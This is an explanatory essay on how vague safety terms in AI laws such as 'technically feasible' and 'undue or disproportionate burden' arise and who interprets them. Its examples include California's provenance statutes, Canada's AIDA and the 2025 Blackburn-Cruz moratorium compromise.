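# Vague safety language in AI legislation and who decides what it means

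## What is vague safety language, and who gives it meaning?

Vague safety language is statutory wording that makes a duty, an exemption or a power depend on an idea of safety without defining its limits. Laws on artificial intelligence often use such wording, for example by requiring developers to take "reasonable measures", providers to report "serious" incidents, and platforms to do what is "technically feasible". Phrases like these are much older than AI, and lawyers know them well from the law on accidents, medicines and workplaces. They are harder to apply to AI because the technology changes quickly and courts have had little time to rule on the new statutes.

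Complaints about the wording of AI legislation are common. In August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss staff. The business group CalChamber objected to its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Such objections tend to lump together several different features of a term, which may be flaws or may be what the drafters intended.

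### Vague, ambiguous, undefined and delegated terms

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Somebody has to decide, usually by asking what the rule is for. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A word that has a clear core but also doubtful cases is **vague**.

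California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires developers to take "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. Curl (2025) discusses this vague term in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. A company with no filter has clearly failed to meet the requirement, but it is unclear whether a company meets it if its filter stops everything except the most inventive requests.

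An **ambiguous** term has two or more distinct meanings, and the reader has to pick one. AB 853, a 2025 California law on labelling AI-generated content, covers websites that offer for download the code or weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of "a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state". The resident could be the person downloading the system, in which case the law covers any model-hosting site that Californians use, or the person who built it, in which case the law covers only sites that host Californians' work. The successive drafts, collected by the news organisation CalMatters in *AB 853* (2025), favour the first meaning. An earlier version covered systems "available for use by a resident of the state", and a late amendment cut "available for use" but left "by a resident of the state".

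A term is **undefined** when the statute supplies no definition, which may do no harm. AB 853 defined "latent" as "present but not manifest". A 2026 law, SB 1000, deleted that definition but still requires AI providers to put a "latent disclosure" in their output (final text in CalMatters, 2026). Few readers will be confused by the word without its definition. A definition does not cure vagueness if its own words are vague. AB 853's platform duties concern data that follows "widely adopted" specifications, but the act does not define how widely a specification must be adopted.

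With a **delegated** term, the legislature leaves somebody else to define it, as if the park sign read "no vehicles, as listed by the warden". California's consumer privacy statute deliberately leaves much of the law on automated decision-making to regulations written by the state's privacy agency. MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* reports that those regulations apply to a "significant decision", which they define by a list that includes lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

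### The job a phrase does

The effect of a vague phrase depends largely on its function in the statute. It may state a purpose, set a standard of care (how carefully someone must act), trigger a duty, create an exemption, or grant power to an official.

| Phrase | Where it stands | Job | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the extent technically feasible over time" | Findings at the head of SB 1000 | Statement of purpose | Obliges nobody, though a judge may use it to interpret other clauses |
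| "reasonable care" | Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024 | Standard of care | Developers of high-risk systems must protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, to a level that others will judge |
| "identifiable third-party licensee" | SB 1000, on licensed systems | Trigger | A provider that knows such a licensee has made a system non-compliant has 72 hours to act; without that knowledge, the clock never starts |
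| "reasonable limitations on access" | SB 1000, on the public tool for checking content | Carve-out | A provider may restrict a tool that it must otherwise keep open to all |
| "risk of harm to health and safety" | EU AI Act, Article 7 | Grant of power | The European Commission may add uses to the list of high-risk systems |

The word "reasonable" appears twice in the table, and a generous reading of it has opposite effects in the two laws. In Colorado's act, which *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the signature legislation on biased automated decisions, a generous reading requires more of the company. In SB 1000's carve-out, it lets the company withhold more from the public on security grounds.

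Triggers need particular attention because they determine whether a duty applies at all. If an event falls outside "critical safety incident" in California's frontier AI law, or outside "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, the reporting duty attached to that term never arises, however strict the rest of the clause may be. A purpose clause, by contrast, can stay vague for decades with little harm to anyone.

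### A worked example: "to the extent technically feasible"

AB 853 amended the California AI Transparency Act, a 2024 statute that requires makers of image, video and audio generators to mark their output. The marks are a form of provenance data, which is information in or alongside a file about its origin and later changes. From 1 January 2027, the amended act also applies to large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A platform must detect provenance data, show users what it indicates and let them inspect it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also requires that a platform "not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" the data from content.

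The enacted text applies the feasibility limit to the ban on stripping data and to the separate duties on camera makers, but not to a platform's duties to detect and display the data. Curl treats the phrase as a limit on detecting and labelling, and worries that platforms could use it to avoid the rule by claiming that detection is infeasible after a screenshot or crop destroys the data. Under the enacted text, though, a platform that receives a screenshot with no data left has met its duty to detect once it has checked. The dispute over feasibility is about what a platform's own systems do to files that arrive with their data intact.

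Suppose a photo-sharing service shrinks every upload to save storage, and its staff know that this discards the data. Engineers could preserve the data, but only by rebuilding the whole process at great expense.

The drafting history suggests that expense does not count in deciding what is "technically feasible". The 2024 act required AI providers' hidden marks to convey certain facts so far as "technically feasible and reasonable", and the California Legislature used the same pairing for camera makers in drafts of AB 853. On 5 September 2025 amendments removed "and reasonable" from the camera makers' duty. The same amendments softened a flat ban on stripping by platforms by adding "technically feasible" alone. The drafters presumably intended the removal to change the duty's meaning. Two trade groups opposed to the bill, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, seem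 to have read it the same way, since they acknowledged that it now mentioned feasibility but still called the camera requirements "commercially impractical".

There is a respectable argument that cost should count. Almost anything is possible for a company that will spend without limit, so a court may hesitate to ignore cost altogether. California's Environmental Quality Act also defines "feasible" by economic as well as technological factors. And legislative staff, summarising the September amendments for the final vote, described a ban on stripping "to the extent feasible", without the adverb. But their summary is not part of the statute, which includes the adverb, so the reading that excludes cost looks somewhat stronger.

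Curl observes that the statute also does not specify when feasibility is assessed. A court could assess it once, when the duty begins or when the platform launches a feature, or again each time a file passes through. Curl adds that a continuing test makes it hard for a platform to know whether it is in compliance. The text leans towards a continuing test, because a ban on stripping applies to each act of stripping and AB 853 treats every day of violation as a separate violation. The camera duties, however, attach to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, which points to a single assessment for each device. The phrase "over time" in SB 1000's findings supports a continuing test a little, although the findings were not binding and came a year later.

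What the photo service owes depends on how the two answers combine:

- **Cost excluded, one assessment in January 2027:** it must rebuild now, and may then ignore any later invention that could rescue data it had no way of saving at the start.
- **Cost excluded, continuing assessment:** it must rebuild now and adopt those inventions as they appear.
- **Cost counts, one assessment:** if the expense is too great in January 2027, it may discard data indefinitely.
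- **Cost counts, continuing assessment:** it may discard data until somebody offers an affordable fix, and must then use it.

The same five words therefore support anything from immediate reconstruction to no change at all.

### From the bill to the courtroom

Bill drafters have the first and largest say in what the language means, and they often work in a hurry. The Senate and Assembly held their final votes on AB 853 within a week of the September amendments, and the trade groups complained that the new provisions "lack clarity". In a handbook on AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman found that legislators also often reuse existing definitions, whole or lightly modified, with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. Once a bill is law, its drafters cannot control how others read it and can only try to persuade the legislature to amend it.

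California's legislature amended this law through AB 2713, signed on 30 September 2026, which rewrote the platform duties before they began. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), the bill began with copyright owners, who feared that letting users download content with its provenance data would encourage piracy. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) addresses this concern in some detail. It also extends the stripping ban to content that users download from a platform. The sentence extending the ban includes the phrase "to the extent technically feasible", which the legislature left undefined nine months after Curl had published his questions about cost and timing.

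An agency can give binding answers to such questions only if the legislature has delegated that power to it. It then uses **rulemaking**. In the usual American procedure, the agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes written comments from anyone, responds to the main objections and issues a final text, which companies must obey much as they obey a statute. The process is slow, and the agency must stay within the delegation. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 ended federal judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but left express delegations in place, so Garcia and Tursman overstate its effect when they write that Congress can no longer give agencies this role.

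An agency without delegated power to make regulations can still issue **guidance**, a published account of how it reads the law. Guidance is quicker to produce and easier to revise than regulations, and companies take it seriously because they can infer from it who is likely to be sued, but it does not bind courts. AB 853 gives the attorney general no power to make regulations about feasibility. This limits one of Curl's proposals, which is for the attorney general to require platforms to review new techniques periodically and adopt feasible ones within, say, 12 to 18 months. The attorney general could announce that timetable as an enforcement policy, but making it compulsory would take another statute.

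**Enforcement discretion** is the freedom to choose which violations to pursue. It shapes meaning without published text, because a clause that nobody enforces has, in practice, its narrowest reading. Enforcement also depends on staffing. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025) records the state Department of Justice's estimate that enforcement would take two more deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary, and that its existing budget could not cover them. City attorneys and county counsel may also sue, so the law could be enforced even if the state holds back. AB 853 set the penalty at $5,000 per violation. At one count per day, a violation that lasts a year would come to about $1.8 million, perhaps less than the photo service would spend on rebuilding. The act also leaves open whether every stripped file counts as a separate violation.

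Standard-setters, the bodies that publish technical specifications, cannot punish anyone, but AB 2713 gives their work legal weight. It requires platforms to act only on data that follows or is compatible with the "widely adopted specifications" of an established standard-setter, which it does not name. TechNet and its ally pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry-led group whose standards were still in development. The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed AB 853, has published a competing specification. Since a specification becomes widely adopted when companies adopt it, the regulated firms have some influence over how far the duty extends.

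Companies gain more influence over what vague terms mean by being the first to comply. Curl points out that courts often measure reasonableness against prevailing industry practice, so the common approach becomes the standard and companies have little incentive to exceed it. "Technically feasible" may work differently, because if one platform preserves provenance data through compression, its competitors can't easily claim that it's impossible. Companies' interpretations aren't binding, and they often start from a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists AI providers' duty to embed hidden marks "to the extent technically feasible" among the things SB 1000 left unchanged. But in the earlier law, the feasibility wording qualified particular features of the mark. SB 1000 moved it to the front of the sentence, where it qualifies the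 duty to include a mark at all, a change that a client relying on the summary could miss.

Courts come last and have the most authority. **Judicial review** is their power to check what the other branches have done. A company can challenge a regulation by arguing that the agency went beyond its delegation or skipped a required step, or it can challenge the statute itself. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal judges have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, reasoning that the laws' breadth could chill parody and satire. A court can also settle what a clause means when a defendant in an enforcement suit disputes it. But judges must wait for somebody to sue and then rule on that party's facts, and a trial court's reading does not bind other courts until an appeal court adopts it. Who may sue therefore affects how soon a phrase gets an authoritative meaning. California's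 2026 law on companion chatbots and children, SB 1119, lets a child who has suffered actual harm sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. Under AB 853 only public lawyers can sue, and they cannot bring a stripping case before 1 January 2027.

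## Why do legislators leave safety undefined?

A legislature can give its words an authoritative meaning by defining them, long before any court interprets them. California's legislature didn't define "technically feasible" in AB 853 or when it amended the law a year later. Scholars of legislation say such gaps arise because a vague phrase can win votes that a clear one would lose, because drafters run out of time, or because legislators hand over questions they feel unable to answer. The reason matters in deciding who should fill the gap. If legislators meant an agency to do it, a judge has grounds to respect the agency's answer, but those grounds don't exist if nobody noticed the gap.

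### Compromise

*Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* (Grundfest and Pritchard, 2002) argues that legislators often want unclear wording. Suppose half of a chamber wants a strict duty, the other half wants a lenient one, and neither can pass its own version. If both accept a phrase that can be read either way, the bill passes and each side can tell its supporters that it won. Both claims stay believable as long as courts disagree about the phrase. Like most legal scholars, Grundfest and Pritchard call all such text "ambiguous", although much of it is vague in the stricter sense.

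Deliberate vagueness fails if judges can easily extract a single meaning, and they have many techniques for doing so, such as consulting dictionaries and committee reports. But legislators and lobbyists know these techniques too, so they have reason to write text, and put statements on the record, that will defeat them. Judges also may not try very hard to find a single meaning. Grundfest and Pritchard point out that a judge who enjoys discretion has reason to welcome an open phrase, and that courts sometimes write vaguely themselves to hold a majority together. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether legislators will succeed in obscuring a meaning.

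Their test case is a clause in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage weak fraud suits by shareholders. Under the act, a shareholder's complaint must set out facts that support a "strong inference" about the defendant's state of mind, usually that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. A judge dismisses a complaint that falls short, so a great deal of money depends on the word "strong". Key figures in the bill's passage, who represented opposed interest groups, gave inconsistent accounts of what the phrase meant.

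The federal appeal courts then split three ways. Some accepted evidence that the defendant had a motive and an opportunity to commit fraud, some demanded more, and the rest held that Congress had neither adopted nor rejected any particular method of proof. The Supreme Court settled the matter only in 2007, holding in *Tellabs v. Makor* that the inference of guilt must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocence. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the act's wording had given the courts "significant lawmaking authority".

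Even the Court's new test had two meanings. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, showed this by adapting an example of Justice Scalia's. A jade falcon disappears from a room to which only A, B and C had access, and the owner sues A. If the court compares A's guilt with each other explanation separately, A is as likely to be the thief as B or C, so the suit survives. If it compares A's guilt with the other explanations combined, the odds are two to one that B or C took the falcon, so the suit fails.

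A compromise phrase kept courts divided for about twelve years, but we can't infer from this case how often legislators compromise this way, because Grundfest and Pritchard picked the statute to fit their test. The split among courts also doesn't prove that the vagueness was deliberate, since judges can disagree just as easily about a carelessly chosen word. The conflicting statements made before the vote are better evidence of that. In AI legislation, one would look for this pattern in text that declared opponents negotiated, such as the 2025 wording on state AI laws that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz worked out.

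### What congressional drafters report

Members of Congress rarely write statutory text themselves, leaving it to their staff. The best evidence on how those staff see their work comes from *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013), which reports interviews with 137 congressional staff over five months in 2011 and 2012. Nearly all were lawyers with responsibility for drafting. Each interview covered the same 171 questions, and respondents could add comments. The staff came from 26 committees and the two non-partisan offices that draft bills for members, and were split almost evenly by party and by chamber.

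Asked why statutes contain ambiguities, the drafters agreed with nearly every reason on offer:

| Reason for ambiguity | Share of drafters who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| Wish to delegate the decision to an agency | 91% |

The percentages count the people who recognised each reason, not the unclear clauses each reason produced, so they can't be used to rank the reasons. A drafter who saw one clause left open for lack of time and fifty left open to get a deal could have agreed with both statements. At least for these respondents, though, the survey does rule out compromise, haste or delegation as the sole explanation.

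The sample was also limited. Congress has no list of staff who draft, so Gluck and Bressman could not sample at random. They relied on volunteers, who made up about a fifth of an estimated 650 committee and drafting-office lawyers. The volunteers were somewhat older than their colleagues and had attended higher-ranked law schools. They may therefore know more than the average drafter about how courts read statutes, so the average drafter may have larger gaps in knowledge than the survey found.

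Some of those gaps suggest that much unclear wording is accidental. The drafters did not generally consult dictionaries, even though they knew that the Supreme Court does. Different committees often wrote different parts of a statute, with little attempt to use words consistently throughout. The drafters also could not always have known which words would cause trouble. Courts have had to decide whether to accept agencies' readings of such seemingly clear words as "charge", "percentile" and "student". In their second article on the survey, Bressman and Gluck stress how much personnel, committee structure and procedure determine the details of a text.

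Respondents to the survey also did not strongly identify judicial deference to agencies as a reason for leaving text unclear. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges deferred to agencies on how to fill gaps in statutes. Most respondents knew the doctrine, and 58% said it played a role in their drafting. For 29%, that meant thinking about how precisely to write if they wanted to restrain an agency. If respondents were right about their own motives, the end of *Chevron* deference will not make Congress write more clearly, and it has removed one modest incentive to do so.

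### Expertise and political trust

*Delegating Powers* (1999), an influential book by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, compares Congress's choice to delegate to a manufacturer's choice between making a part and buying it. Writing detailed policy in committee takes time, bargaining and technical knowledge that members often lack. An agency can do that work instead, but it may pursue its own aims or the president's. The book argues that Congress therefore delegates when doing the work itself would hurt its members more politically than losing control would. Epstein and O'Halloran predicted more delegation on technically complex subjects and less when the president belongs to the opposing party, and they found both patterns in major federal laws passed after the Second World War. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the book for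 the point that Congress often creates an agency because it doesn't understand what is happening in a field.

Gluck and Bressman's interviews support the account with some qualifications. When asked whether one-party control of Congress and the White House matters to delegation, 40% of the drafters said it always or often does, 36% said sometimes, and 22% said rarely or never. Thirteen remarked that administrations change and that drafters write for the longer term. Others cared less about party than about the agency's reputation. One recalled that Congress wrote the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 in specific terms because drafters knew the agency in charge had problems, which suggests that safety legislation doesn't have to be vague.

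Defining a safety term involves both the kinds of question that drafters say they delegate and the kinds they keep. In the survey, 99% of respondents said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, and 93% said the same of matters within an agency's expertise. Only 28% said so of major policy questions, and 33% of questions of major political significance. Deciding which AI systems are dangerous enough to regulate takes engineering knowledge, but it also determines which industries the law burdens, so a drafter could treat the same definition as a technical detail or as the central political choice in the bill.

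### The price of deciding early

Delegation and vagueness can also save money, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) works out when they do. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a judge or official looks at what they did. A rule can be as simple as a one-line speed limit or as complex as a hundred-page code. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody must research the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge who hears a dispute, must work out the answer again.

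Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and a standard costs 2. Each time a company, official or court has to work out what the law requires, the rule costs another 1 and the standard another 3. After *n* such cases, the rule has cost 10 + *n* and the standard 2 + 3*n*. Both have cost 14 after four cases. With more cases than that, the rule is cheaper because its extra drafting cost of 8 is spread over more uses.

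Now suppose the technology changes so fast that the legislature must rewrite the rule after every three cases, at a cost of 10 each time. Each version saves 2 per case compared with the standard, or 6 in total, which is less than the next rewrite costs. A rewritten rule would have to last five cases to break even. The standard needs no redrafting, because whoever applies it can take account of current technology.

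| Cases | Standard | Rule, never rewritten | Rule, rewritten by the legislature every three cases | Rule, rewritten by an agency every three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| 12 | 38 | 22 | 52 | 30 |

The last column adds another invented assumption, that the legislature spends 2 on a statute delegating the details and an agency then spends 4 on each version of the rule. The rule again costs less than the standard from the fifth case on, even though the technology changes just as fast. Rapid change is therefore a good argument against fixing technical details in a statute, but a weaker one for giving companies only the word "reasonable" if an agency can write and revise rules cheaply.

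The number of cases also matters. A law that applies to a handful of frontier developers may never generate enough cases to justify a detailed rule, whereas a labelling duty that thousands of firms must interpret probably will. Precision has another benefit that the table leaves out. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. For a safety law, greater compliance may matter more than legal fees.

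The legislature also bears only the cost of drafting, while companies, agencies and courts bear most of the cost of each case. *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions* (Robinson, 2013) describes a "legislative market failure" in which Congress writes statutes that are less clear than they should be because it doesn't bear the full cost of the ambiguity. In the table's twelve-case row, with stable technology, choosing the standard saves the legislature 8 and costs everyone else 24. A legislature that considers only its own time will still choose the standard.

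Some firms burdened by vague safety language may also benefit from it. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) extends the analysis to regulators who don't know how expensive compliance is. Under a standard, such a regulator can watch what firms do, infer their costs and set a more suitable requirement. But a firm that is large relative to its market will anticipate this and adjust its conduct to influence the eventual requirement. In the model, firms can't influence a rule fixed in advance this way, though in practice a large firm can still lobby whoever writes the rule. Several AI firms are that large, so a vague duty may give them influence that smaller competitors lack.

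### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came close to enacting an AI law that left its central term to be defined later. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. Most of the act's safety duties applied only to a "high-impact system". Those responsible for such a system would have had to assess and mitigate its risks, monitor whether the mitigation worked, and notify a minister if its use caused or was likely to cause "material harm". The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set out in regulations, which the federal cabinet would write later. The term was therefore delegated rather than vague, since a vague term has some clear cases and this one had none without the regulations.

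Compromise is a poor explanation for the open definition. Both sides can claim victory over a vague phrase only if it has some content for them to interpret differently, and this definition had none. The bill also contained it when introduced, before Parliament began bargaining. Ministers or departments may have disagreed privately and postponed the question to avoid a conflict, but cabinet papers are confidential. The open definition earned little goodwill, since critics complained that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it would cover.

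The government's own explanation was that the technology keeps changing. In a companion document of March 2023, the innovation department presented regulations as a flexible way to keep up, and it expected to need about two years after the bill passed to consult on them and write them. Kaplow makes the same case for letting someone other than the legislature write the rule. Companies would have known the criteria before the duties applied to them, so for this term they would have faced a rule, although it would have been written after the bill passed.

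Uncertainty about the technology can't fully explain why the Canadian bill lacked a list of high-risk uses. The European Commission had published such a list in its draft AI Act more than a year before the bill appeared, and Canada could have borrowed from it. In November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments listing seven classes, including systems used in employment decisions, health care and policing. Officials may have learned enough by then to write the list. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and the amendments added duties for general-purpose systems. Or officials may have been able to write most of the list in 2022 but not taken the time. Critics had complained from the start that the government held no public consultation before introducing the bill, which fits the second possibility.

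Epstein and O'Halloran's reasoning suggests a further motive. Congress gives up some control when it delegates to the executive, but in Canada the executive wrote the bill, which gave the cabinet the power to define its main term. Its drafters ran hardly any risk of losing control by delegating, so they had reason to prefer it whether or not they understood the technology. The opposition parties, which together held a majority in the House of Commons, had more control to lose.

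The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session and the bill with it. The open definition may have slowed the bill by giving critics an obvious target, but the privacy provisions were also contentious, and prorogation would have ended a pending bill however precise its definition.

### Telling deliberate vagueness from haste

Grundfest and Pritchard write that a formal test of their theory requires a statute whose ambiguity was "willful rather than inadvertent". Such a statute is hard to find, but some kinds of evidence help.

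An express grant of rulemaking power is probably the best sign that legislators meant someone else to decide. In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 88% of drafters said that such a grant is always or often relevant to whether they intend an agency to fill gaps. The Canadian bill included one for "high-impact system", so that gap was clearly deliberate. AB 853 has none for "technically feasible", so California's legislators probably did not intend to leave the phrase to the attorney general.

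Successive drafts of a bill can show that a wording choice was deliberate. Somebody decided to remove "and reasonable" from AB 853's duties on camera makers, because amendments took it out. The same bill's garbled phrase "by a resident of the state" looks much more like an accident, because no faction had any obvious use for it. A long public series of amendments, like the one behind California's SB 53, gives readers more evidence of such choices than a text that appears complete on the last night of a session.

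Compromise and haste are hard to tell apart as causes of vague wording because negotiators tend to leave the contested points until last, when they have the least time. A clause may be vague because the two sides could not agree by the deadline, and then both explanations are true of it. This makes it harder to infer the cause from where the vagueness falls, even though compromise should concentrate it on the contested points and haste should spread it across the bill, including places where nobody disagrees. The 99% of drafters who cited consensus and the 92% who cited lack of time may often have had the same clauses in mind.

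It is also unclear whose intention counts. Manning (2015), replying to Gluck and Bressman in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds their results illuminating but sees no reason in them to give up scepticism about legislative intent. The many members of a legislature may share no intention on a hard question. One senator may insist on "reasonable" to weaken a duty, a colleague may accept it as ordinary legal language, and most of the chamber may vote without noticing the word. In that case, whether the legislature was vague on purpose has no single answer, even if the record is complete.

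Drafters added "technically feasible" to AB 853's stripping ban days before the final votes. They may have left it undefined to soften the platforms' opposition, because they had no time, or because they assumed engineers would know what it meant. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for AB 2713, since Curl's questions about the phrase were in print by then, but the published drafts don't show whether anyone working on that bill had read them.

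## How can one safety clause be read both for and against safety measures?

On 29 June 2025, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise clause meant to protect state child-safety laws, and within hours critics argued that it would disable them. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that this moratorium would block laws protecting children and musicians. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of state law. Axios (2025) quoted Blackburn as pleased that the text would now "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

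The exemption, though, covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. Few safety laws cost AI companies nothing, so much depended on what those words meant and which laws they applied to.

The moratorium was also tied to funding. Cruz's first version threatened to cut off states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A later version restricted only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, so in principle a state could have refused that money and kept its laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, doubted that states would have a free choice, because the commerce secretary had to approve their broadband plans and could insist that they take the money.

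### Which laws the burden test governs

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reproduces the exempting sentence, which has this structure:

- **General class:** a "generally applicable law or regulation",
- **Examples:** "such as" laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness,
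- **Last item:** "or a body of common law" (law that judges develop case by case, such as negligence),
- **Burden test:** "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems,
- **Purpose:** to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law.

The sentence is ambiguous as well as vague because the burden test could apply to everything before it or only to the common law. If it applies only to the common law, a state's child-safety statute is exempt however heavily it burdens AI, but if it applies to everything, the statute must pass the test to be exempt.

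On the night of the announcement, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). In their reading, the comma between the burden test and the list "strongly suggests" that the test covers the whole list. The Supreme Court has given commas similar weight. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), where no comma came before the qualifier, the Court applied it only to the last item in a list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), where the qualifier followed a comma, the Court applied it to both of the preceding verbs.

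Cantwell's copy of the sentence, however, has no comma at that point. The copy is probably inexact, since it also lacks the commas a drafter would normally put around "without undue or disproportionate burden" and has "purpose" where Arnold and Bullock quote "purposes".

The case for the wider reading doesn't depend on the comma. The sentence ends by referring to the purposes of "the law or regulation", repeating its opening words, and lawyers don't usually call the common law "a law or regulation". Arnold and Bullock also argue from common sense that a body of law as general as the common law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a burden test for it alone would have little effect. The labour federation AFL-CIO disagreed about the common law. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee circulated, it warned that even long-standing common law might become unenforceable against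 AI abuses, a concern that remains under either reading of the list.

Supporters relied on the sentence's opening instead. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws and that the compromise "simply adds a few specific mentions" of them. On this view, the loophole critics described did not exist. R Street expected states to abuse the exemption by finding creative ways to pass AI regulation under the label of general law.

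That reading makes sense for consumer-protection or civil-rights law, but under it Blackburn gets less than she announced. If the list only gives examples of general laws, it doesn't cover a child-safety statute written specifically for chatbots, even though it names "child online safety". Cantwell made this point about laws that require companies to disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot, and about robocall laws. She noted that Arkansas has restricted automatic telephone dialling since 1981 and that such laws treat machines differently from human callers. The robocall example is weaker because a machine that only dials numbers may not count as an AI or automated decision system.

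Arnold and Bullock also noticed that the compromise could narrow the exemption, even though it appeared to widen it. The earlier text exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test. They thought some facial-recognition and data-protection laws might lose protection under the new text that they had the day before. Another paragraph required any fee or bond under an exempt law to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for other systems. A state would therefore have had to show that its law was general, that it didn't burden AI too much and that its fees met these requirements.

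### What makes a burden disproportionate

"Disproportionate" implies a comparison, but the sentence doesn't specify with what. Arnold and Bullock compare the burden on AI with the burden on everything else. A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same comparison in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The coalition wrote that many recent state laws respond to problems that algorithms created, so "they burden AI systems by design". EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, made a similar argument.

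A state attorney general would compare the burden with the law's purpose, and the closing words about purposes give that reading some support. Suppose a law against voice cloning costs AI companies $9 million and everybody else $1 million, and saves performers $50 million. AI companies bear nine-tenths of the cost, which looks disproportionate beside other businesses. Measured against the harm prevented, $9 million is modest. (The figures are invented.)

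Comparing a law's burden with its purpose would not settle whether the burden is "undue". The clause joins the two words with "or", so a law would fail if its burden were either. Judges usually take "undue" to mean more than the circumstances justify, so they would have to decide how much protection for a child or a singer justifies a given expense for a company. State legislatures had made that judgment when they passed the laws, and the burden test would have moved it to the federal courts.

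Cantwell and the coalition both said that states would have to prove there was no undue burden, and Cantwell said the same of school districts and parents. The clause doesn't assign the burden of proof, but their claim is plausible because American courts generally make whoever relies on an exception to a statute prove that it applies. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to be able to sue states to block enforcement. In such a suit, the company would argue that the moratorium covered the state's law, and the state would probably have to prove the exemption. In a parent's suit against a social media platform, the platform would raise the moratorium as a defence and the parent would rely on the exemption. A school district would have difficulty proving what it costs to change a recommendation algorithm, since the platform holds the figures.

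### Tennessee's ELVIS Act under each reading

The ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee statute, was the law Blackburn was best known for wanting to save. Its name stands for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security. One provision bars people from making commercial use of someone's voice, or a simulation of it, without permission. An advertiser can break this rule by using either a human impersonator or a computer-generated voice. Another provision creates liability for distributing an algorithm, tool or other technology whose main function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. It isn't limited to AI, but makers of voice-cloning software are its obvious targets.

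| How a court reads the exemption | Ban on using a voice | Liability for cloning tools |
|---|---|---|
| Burden test covers only the common law, and naming a type of law is enough to exempt it | Survives | Survives |
| Burden test covers every law, and the court weighs the burden against the law's purpose | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Burden test covers every law, and the court compares AI with other technology, provision by provision | Probably survives | Probably blocked |
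| Same comparison, but the court judges the act as a whole | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |

Arnold and Bullock write that laws like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", so Blackburn's laws would most likely not be protected. That seems right for the act's tool provision but hasty for its ban on using a voice. Whether a court could separate the two depends on the phrase "may address". If the phrase describes a type of law, the whole act is either exempt or not. If it grants permission, the act may apply to AI up to the point where the burden becomes undue, and a judge could keep part of it.

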